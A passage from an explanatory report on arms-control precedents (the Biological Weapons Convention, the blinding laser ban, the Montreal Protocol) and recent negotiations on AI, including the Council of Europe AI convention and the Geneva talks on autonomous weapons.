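The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted this partly because they thought a country would gain little by cheating with biological weapons.

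The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines but worked on weapons, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a violation, but could not prove it. Western governments got a detailed account from inside the programme only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

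Inspections might also have helped the United States convince the Soviet Union that it had given up biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation. The United States had really stopped, but it had no accepted way to prove it.

In the 1990s governments tried to add a binding protocol with declarations and laboratory visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The next serious attempt began in 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates in Geneva went through a draft report in August 2026, marking passages green for formal agreement and yellow for informal agreement. By the end of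 the session the two colours covered 93.5 percent of the text.

The talks were further from success than that figure suggests. Every state has to consent to the report, and delegates can withdraw their agreement to any passage if they do not accept the whole. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. Importing countries wanted to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters wanted to keep control over such sales. The report would set up one body to review new science and another to organise assistance. On verification, delegates were still arguing over what a further working group should discuss, so even complete success in the talks would leave the treaty without inspectors.

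The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a message to delegates, pointed out that the convention still has no way to verify compliance. The group must report to a conference of the convention's members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process could collapse without agreement.

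CBW Events nevertheless gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible but, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, hard to test.

### How the laser ban came about

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets. The eye focuses a laser beam onto a small point on the retina, so even a fairly weak laser can destroy someone's sight. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) listed reported laser weapon programmes in the United States, France, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Germany. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons without fully fielding one. Its most advanced model, the Laser Countermeasure System, was mounted on a rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) away. The Chinese company Norinco was advertising a tripod-mounted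 device, the ZM-87, that could injure eyes at two to three kilometres.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. American military lawyers did not consider such weapons unlawful. In a 1988 legal opinion, reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross, they treated the failure of Swedish proposals as a sign that other countries did not want a ban either. Most governments had no view. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the negotiations, recalls that many thought such weapons were science fiction (Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*).

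Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts to establish the facts about blinding lasers. After a general discussion, specialists in lasers and the eye studied what the beams do to the retina. Surgeons and psychiatrists then compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, officials and scientists disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but most favoured a specific rule. The Red Cross later condensed the findings into an eight-page brochure, with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on its cover. Medical associations, veterans' groups and human rights organisations joined the campaign.

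Public anger about landmines had by then led governments to prepare a review of a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, and Sweden pressed them until they left room for other proposals. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser ban, and the United States was the only one at the preparatory talks to oppose it outright. That spring Norinco showed its device at an arms fair, and the American rifle laser was close to production. Neither product had hurt anyone, but Doswald-Beck credits the news about them with ending much of the remaining indifference, an effect that people often expect only from a crisis.

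The American position changed within a few months. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, many previously unknown to the public. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding. Perry found little enthusiasm for blinding among senior officers, and Jan Lodal, one of his officials, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. On 1 September, Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations on a ban.

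The day before, the army had signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 rifle lasers, part of a plan to buy about 2,500. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's wording was meant to protect the programme, since the army classed the laser as a weapon against optical equipment. But in October, during the final negotiations in Vienna, the Pentagon cancelled the programme. A spokesman said the decision might help stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. This is the best evidence that the ban required some change in behaviour, because the United States gave up a product it had just ordered and could have defended under the wording of the new rule.

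### A narrow rule that is hard to check

The protocol that states adopted on 13 October 1995 forbids using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It covers damage to the naked eye or to an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It exempts blindness incidental to other military uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment.

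The exemption is awkward because a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate, so the exemption doesn't cover it. Arkin regards the wording as a loophole. Many delegations had also wanted a general rule against using any laser to blind. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder could face war crimes charges, and the final text only requires states to take "all feasible precautions".

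Ten states wanted to ban the production of blinding lasers as well. Four states objected that this would need verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The parties may therefore still build and store the lasers. An Austrian proposal that the parties at least consult one another about suspected violations was also dropped, mainly for lack of time.

Twenty years later, Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no party had ever broken the ban and that no state had used such a weapon in armed conflict. Several incidents make it difficult to be so certain:

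- In 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer suffered lasting eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship near Washington State. Investigators never confirmed that the ship carried a laser.
- In 2003 a laser lit up two American helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* reports that intelligence officials suspected a ZM-87 bought by North Korea.
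- In 2015 a Chinese military report described the country's "blinding laser weapons". An American official told the Washington Free Beacon of concerns about a breach.

None of these is a proven violation. The protocol was not yet in force in 1997, North Korea has never joined it, and China is legally allowed to possess the weapons. If China sold a ZM-87 after accepting the protocol in 1998, the sale was illegal, but outsiders don't know whether or when it sold one.

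Armies also kept a substitute: dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind people only temporarily. These remain legal, and the American military considers them essential for avoiding deaths, according to SeaLight. But a laser that dazzles at one distance can cause permanent damage at a shorter one, so an observer who sees a soldier with a laser may be unable to tell whether it is a legal dazzler or a banned weapon.

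### Do states ban early only what they do not want?

Crootof thinks the ban on blinding lasers succeeded because states gave up little by accepting it. Crootof combines a study of past weapons bans with similar work by the legal scholar Sean Watts and concludes that bans tend to succeed when, among other conditions, the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, armies have not yet adopted it, and others can identify violations. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. Human Rights Watch, which wanted the ban, found their military value very limited. A gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit, and ordinary long-range weapons already did most of what a laser could do in a major battle.

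Other bans made in advance fit this account. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 keeps military bases out of Antarctica, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 keeps them off the ocean floor. The nuclear powers lost little by giving up these places because they had missiles on land and in submarines.

Yet the low value of blinding lasers was less obvious beforehand than it seems now. Arkin reports that by 1992 the American army, marines and special forces had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons. The marines later ranked one 14th among 29 types of equipment they needed for close combat. Nobody made the armed forces justify these requests until the campaign led the Pentagon to review its programmes, and Lodal denied that there was any military need only after that review.

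Supporters of early bans reply that timing matters as well as military value. Before a weapon enters service, no factory depends on orders for it and no army has trained around it. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which uses the laser ban to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons, adds that any advantage from blinding lasers would have been brief. Experts told the Red Cross in 1991 that rich countries could keep them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. After that, their own soldiers would face them too, so even the leading armies had reason to prefer that nobody had them.

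The Vienna conference is a rough test of the two explanations. Governments called it because landmines were maiming civilians, but they deadlocked on landmines and agreed to ban blinding lasers, which had far fewer known victims. Human suffering alone clearly did not decide the outcome. Armies around the world already had landmines, which supports the argument about timing, but they also found them useful, which supports Crootof.

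The United States gave up biological weapons after it had built laboratories, a test site and an arsenal, so a ban can come late if the country that has the weapon thinks it can do without it. In 1899, European powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas, before anyone had fired them in a major war, but both sides used gas shells on a huge scale during the First World War. An early ban is easier to agree on, but it may not survive once the parties start to value what they gave up. The Soviet biological programme supports the same conclusion.

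### What carries over to AI

Like both technologies, AI is dual-use. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, the same laser can measure a distance or blind someone, and a model that finds software flaws can help a defender or an attacker. Harmful uses can also be concealed, because outsiders can't easily see what a model is for. Training the largest models is harder to hide than growing bacteria because it takes large data centres, but a finished model can run on far less equipment.

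The biggest difference between these bans and limits on AI is how much value governments expect to give up. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI poses a risk of human extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and that limiting it also means economic sacrifice, as environmental rules can. Governments that renounced germ weapons or blinding lasers did not expect to miss out on new medicines or faster growth. They could also make the bans permanent, whereas Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI provide for an end to the restrictions, because a broad limit would also hold back the benefits.

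It is also too late to limit AI as a whole before an industry exists, but it may not be too late for particular uses that armies and companies do not yet depend on. A ban on one such use would resemble the laser protocol, which let armies keep their range-finders. A cap on training would be more like a ban on all powerful lasers, which no government proposed in Vienna.

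## The Montreal Protocol: a binding limit on an industry

Governments have agreed once to close down a profitable civilian industry, the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, cleaned circuit boards and filled insulating foam. They are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a binding agreement that every member of the United Nations has since joined, countries cut CFC production and then ended nearly all of it.

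### From a theory to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. American consumers began to avoid aerosols, and in 1978 the United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs. European governments did not follow. In the early 1980s new reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and interest faded.

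The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. At the last moment, the United States and its allies won a resolution that let the UN Environment Programme reopen talks, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because their computers rejected such low readings as errors. Negotiations on the protocol began in late 1986 and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

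Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole mattered. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes it as spurring governments on. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists had regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and Benedick calls the treaty "preventive action on a global scale". Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, agree that the science was unsettled but consider the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because the image frightened people in a way that a gradual decline had not. But Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, cites an American poll from the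 winter after the signing in which ozone loss ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems.

Governments had set the 1987 target before the British scientists reported the ozone hole, so the hole can't explain why the talks took place. It may help explain why they succeeded, since American officials and companies moved towards controls in 1986. The hole had not visibly hurt anyone, so it was a warning rather than a disaster.

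The 1987 protocol was also much weaker than the treaty became. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1999, which governments accepted while the danger was still theoretical. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole and that ozone had already thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out only after they had this proof, at a meeting in London in June 1990 that set a deadline of 2000.

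### How the treaty works

The negotiators expected to revise the limits. Independent panels of experts review the science and the available technology, and the parties can then vote to tighten the limits on any chemical already covered, with the result binding them all. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify. The list grew from eight chemicals in the original protocol to more than 90. A government that doubted the science could accept the first cuts without committing to a ban, although it risked stricter limits later.

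The limits apply to consumption as well as production. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as consuming 70. If the treaty had capped only production, a country could have closed its factories and bought the same gases abroad.

Parties may not trade with non-parties in CFCs or in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The negotiators had also planned to ban trade in goods, such as electronics, that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Experts found that this was not feasible.

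Poorer countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, though their use was growing quickly. Early in the talks an Indian diplomat told Benedick: "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 the parties added a fund through which rich countries pay poorer ones to switch away from CFCs, and by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion. In return, developing countries accepted the same final limits as everyone else. They also wanted companies to be required to license the replacement technology to them, but governments refused.

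### DuPont changes sides

The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with half the American market and 27 percent of the world market in 1985. In the 1970s it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by destroying ozone, but it also led the industry's opposition to controls. In September 1986 it publicly supported a worldwide limit. Early in 1988 it still told American senators that the evidence did not justify severe cuts. That March, soon after the international panel reported, it announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

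DuPont said it had followed the science. In a 1986 statement, the company explained that it had thought there was time to wait for research because any ozone loss would be gradual and world CFC production was not growing. By the mid-1980s production was growing again, and two DuPont scientists calculated in 1986 that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested.

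Maxwell and Briscoe believe that profit and the threat of regulation mattered too. The aerosol ban had left American factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices had stagnated. The replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the expertise or money to make them. But customers had no reason to pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so the market for replacements depended on regulation. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing. It preferred a treaty that would bind its European competitors too, since American producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the aerosol ban.

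Greenpeace offered a more hostile explanation in *Du Pont*, arguing that the chemical industry had always planned to control the market for replacements once regulation came. DuPont's research spending doesn't fit that plan very well. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* (Smith 1998) reports that the company spent nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s and made a concerted effort only after governments had signed the protocol. Smith thinks the company did what was best for its shareholders at each stage. The CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, contrary to some observers' suggestion that expiring patents explained the company's behavior.

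Science, profit and fear of regulation could all have led DuPont to change its position, and nobody can say how much each contributed. It is clearer that the company gave up little, because CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2 percent of its sales, and earned low profits. The change still made the treaty easier to conclude, because the industry now conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years.

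The new business was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the replacements. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

### Why joining became each country's best choice

The companies' cooperation does not explain why nearly every country joined. A country that stayed out would have had the same protection from ultraviolet radiation without giving anything up, and could have attracted the CFC factories that members were closing. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the trade restrictions removed this incentive to stay out.

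A simplified version of the model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows how. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each gains 1 from trading with each of the others. Giving up CFCs costs a country 19 more than it gains from its own cut. Members of the agreement don't trade with non-members. If *k* of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that joins can trade with those *k* but loses trade with the remaining 99 − *k*. It does better by joining if *k* − (99 − *k*) is more than 19, so every country prefers to join once 60 others have, and to stay out when fewer have.

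Protecting the ozone layer was still a prisoner's dilemma, but the decision to join the protocol had become a coordination game, like the trust dilemma between two states. The remaining problem was to get enough countries to join to reach the tipping point. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early members did not risk cutting off trade with most of the world on their own.

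A threat to stop trading also has to be believable, which is difficult because carrying it out usually hurts the country that made it. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to carry it out. If CFC production moved to non-members, the members' cuts would achieve less and their companies would lose business, so they were better off blocking the trade. Barrett notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, which also worked. Barrett thinks the fund mattered mainly because it made joining attractive to poor countries, and because punishing a country that could not afford to comply would have been unfair.

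The timing of ratifications supports this account. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner's statistical study, *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, as showing that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restrictions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's own laboratory experiments, linking trade to the common good didn't always work. Groups tried it more often when any single player could make the link than when a majority was required, but they often failed to coordinate and succeeded less. Barrett regards the starting conditions as unusually favourable, since ozone loss harmed every country and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap.

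### Illegal CFC-11 in the air

The treaty required all countries to stop producing CFCs by 2010. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Emissions in 2014–2016 were 25 percent above their earlier average, according to ACHR News' *The Mysterious Increase in CFC-11 Emissions Has Scientists Baffled*.

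Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma regularly sample air that has blown over from the Asian mainland. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined these measurements with computer models of how wind carries pollution. It found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) more CFC-11 per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the rest because much of the world has no suitable stations nearby. They concluded that old refrigerators and foam were an unlikely source and that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

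In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already documented widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese makers of insulating foam. According to The Conversation (2019), the Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants and promised a further crackdown. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their level before the rise. The exposure probably helped, but measurements of related chemicals suggest that production began to fall in 2017 or 2018, so part of the decline may have come before it.

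The breach did little lasting damage to the ozone layer, but foam and other products in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before, which will leak out over time. Even successful detection can be slow. Emissions began to rise around 2013, but scientists did not announce the increase until 2018 or identify the main source until 2019.

### How far AI resembles CFCs

Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and a similarly small group builds most frontier models. In both cases, governments can reach most of the industry by negotiating with a few companies. CFCs were easy to make, as the illegal producers in China showed, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips. This makes secret production harder for AI at first, but the advantage shrinks if better methods let smaller developers reach the same capability with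 less computing power.

The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. A company that stopped selling CFCs could sell its customers another coolant, and the gas was such a small part of a refrigerator's cost that buyers hardly noticed the higher price. No similar substitute exists for a more capable general AI model, though narrower systems might be enough for some uses. A developer that is good at safety testing could still profit from a rule that made its competitors test as well. DuPont's history suggests looking for limits like this, which would benefit some companies.

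CFC-11 has no natural source and lasts for decades in the air, so scientists in Korea and Japan could detect a violation in China without needing permission to enter the country. Training a model releases no such tracer. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Five years of cheating on CFCs was also tolerable because the damage to the ozone layer built up slowly, whereas a state that cheated on an AI limit for that long might already have won the AI race.

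The two cases differ even more in the benefits countries would give up. Countries that phased out CFCs kept their refrigerators and air conditioners, while a broad limit on AI would hold back much of what governments want from it. This also makes Barrett's mechanism harder to copy. Countries that control the chip supply could refuse to sell to states outside an AI agreement, and would have reason to if development were moving there. That threat might bring in most smaller countries, but it would be much weaker against the United States or China. Either could continue development on its own, and if one stayed out, the other would have a strong reason to leave.

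## Negotiated rules on AI: the Council of Europe convention and the talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may be, but governments have held two formal negotiations on how people may use AI. One took place in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, and produced a treaty in 2024. The other, on weapons that choose their own targets, began in Geneva in 2014 and has not produced one. In both, the countries that wanted strict rules gave up much of what they had asked for to get reluctant countries to agree.

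### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. Each party must ensure, through new or existing measures, that the design, use and retirement of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

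The convention lists principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and leaves each country to turn them into rules. Some duties are more specific. For example, if a city uses software to decide who gets public housing, and the decision significantly affects an applicant's human rights, the applicant must be able to complain to the authorities and get enough information to challenge the decision. Governments must also have a system for identifying and reducing the risks of AI.

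The convention does not ban any AI system. Each party must consider whether a moratorium or ban is needed for uses it believes are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that sees no such use has met this obligation once it has considered the question.

A Conference of the Parties will oversee the convention. Each country must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot fine or expel a country. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. In the terms used in Hoffman's review, the convention has transparency rules and an oversight body but no enforcement mechanism. It gives the European Court of Human Rights no new powers, although people can still bring complaints under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

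### The exemptions and the choice over companies

Three exemptions narrow the convention:

- **National security.** A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.
- **Defence.** The convention does not cover national defence at all. The negotiators had little to bargain over here, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already excludes the subject.
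- **Research.** The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States, which took part in the talks but is not a member of the Council of Europe, wanted it to cover only public authorities, while the European Commission opposed a general exemption for business. Under the compromise, the full set of duties applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party has to "address" the risks, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which the convention does not define.

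The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, almost three months before the convention opened for signature. The EU's own law was therefore already meant to meet the new international obligation, so its compliance has very little depth in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

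### One ratification in two years

A government that signs the convention shows that it intends to join, but only ratification makes the convention binding on it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, 20 countries and the EU had signed by October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Fifteen member states have signed, so enough of them could ratify. After the fifth ratification, three months must pass, and the convention then takes effect at the start of the next month. Even if four countries ratified in December 2026, it would not bind anyone before April 2027.

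The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. Negotiators had weakened the rules on companies largely to suit the United States. The compromise may also have helped persuade Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel to sign, but none of them has ratified the convention either. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

### What changes for a developer of frontier models

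At present the convention changes almost nothing for a company that trains frontier models. Even once it takes effect, it will set no compute threshold and require no particular safety test before release. The research exemption would cover most of the training. It is less clear whether it would cover a developer's internal use of an unreleased model, for example to write code or run experiments, because the convention does not specify whether a system that only its maker uses counts as available for use. Much of the concern about recursive self-improvement is about this kind of internal use.

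In the EU, developers of the largest models already have duties under the AI Act, independent of the convention. If the United States ratified the convention, its government could argue that existing American laws were appropriate measures.

The convention could still make existing rules harder to repeal. Once it is in force, the EU would breach it by abolishing the AI Act without a replacement. That restraint would be weak, because a party can withdraw with about three months' notice.

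### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, which the UN describes as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, as quoted in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which governments added the ban on blinding lasers. The CCW is a framework to which its parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. They adopted the most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left after wars, in 2003.

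The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. The advantage is that whatever passes has the consent of the armies that would have to change, but the least willing country decides how strict the result can be. The parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, but this became possible only after the Pentagon dropped its opposition.

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in informal meetings and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. Since 2024 the group has worked on a draft called the rolling text because its chair revised it between rounds.

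### Banned systems and regulated systems

Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would be hard to persuade governments to accept a complete ban because navies have for decades used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and sailors could not aim fast enough to do the job themselves.

As it stood in 2025, the rolling text would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. For other autonomous weapons, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders would have to limit what kinds of target a weapon could attack, and where and for how long it could operate. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea would probably meet those conditions, but a drone that searches a city for hours for anyone who looks like a fighter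 probably would not.

The ban in this draft would change little, because armies are already forbidden to use indiscriminate weapons. The operating limits could change more, depending on how precisely the final text states them. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross made a stricter proposal to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those designed to attack people. The second ban would deny some armies a weapon they want. It would also be easier to apply than a general test of legality, because it depends on what the weapon is meant to hit.

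Compliance would be hard to verify under either version. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an outside observer of the strike may be unable to tell which happened.

### Where governments stand

JURIST reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms at the November 2026 conference, while Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Russia again cited an earlier paper in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States has not always been far from the treaty's supporters on substance. In 2023 it and several allies proposed text that also separated illegal systems from those that need precautions, but the Biden administration did not want to put it in a treaty.

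China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It described such weapons so narrowly that few armies would want them. For instance, they would be impossible to stop once started and could learn to exceed human expectations, so a drone that its operator could switch off would not be covered. India has called a binding treaty premature and prefers to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto.

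Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 countries that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

Countries have also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023 in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. Resolutions there need only a majority to pass, but they are not binding. Løvold (2026) reported the most recent result in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

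| Year | Main request in the resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | That the UN Secretary-General collect governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| **2024** | Consultations in New York open to all countries | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| **2025** | That the CCW experts finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| **2026** | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

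Support stayed at about 160 countries while the request became more demanding. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026. The other four votes against in 2026 came from Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. India and China did not vote against that year, although India had opposed the first resolution.

Fewer countries support a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution. It called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could mean either a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines. This helps explain why the number of votes was so much higher than the number of countries that Stop Killer Robots counted as supporting a treaty, which was 98.

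### The November 2026 review conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. CCW members hold a major review conference about every five years, and the seventh, from 16 to 20 November that year, only had to decide whether to start negotiating such an agreement. The proposals became weaker as the conference approached.

| | Task | Intended result | Deadline |
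|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven countries, early October** | Negotiate for 25 days | A draft protocol | 2027 |
| **Elmer Schialer of Peru, committee chair, 23 October** | Negotiate for 15 days a year | A draft protocol | 2028 |
| **Conference decision, 21 November** | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument of undecided legal form | 2028 |

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

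The treaty's supporters gave up a commitment to negotiate and a commitment to a protocol. In return, the talks continue, with a deadline and the task of writing a text. Even if the experts finish it, Russia or the United States can still block it or accept it only as guidelines, because the choice of legal form also needs consensus.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, praised it but conceded that people could see the glass as "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that a mandate without a protocol as its goal would be "a meaningless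 waste of resources that states should reject". Supporters of a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway. Rejecting it could have left the experts with no mandate for 2027, and the treaty's opponents would have lost little.

### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has tried to make progress through non-binding agreements. The summits cover all military uses of AI, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. The organisers do not need consensus, since each government decides whether to endorse the closing text.

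About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, supported a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

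The declaration did not restrict which weapons a government could buy, build or use, so governments gave up little by signing it. The fall in support suggests that some now object even to stating shared principles on military AI, at least in this setting. It also makes it less likely that the powers in Geneva are resisting only legal obligations. Even if the United States and Russia want voluntary guidelines there, the American refusal in A Coruña raises doubts about whether they would accept any with much content.

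### Do weak texts lead to stronger ones?

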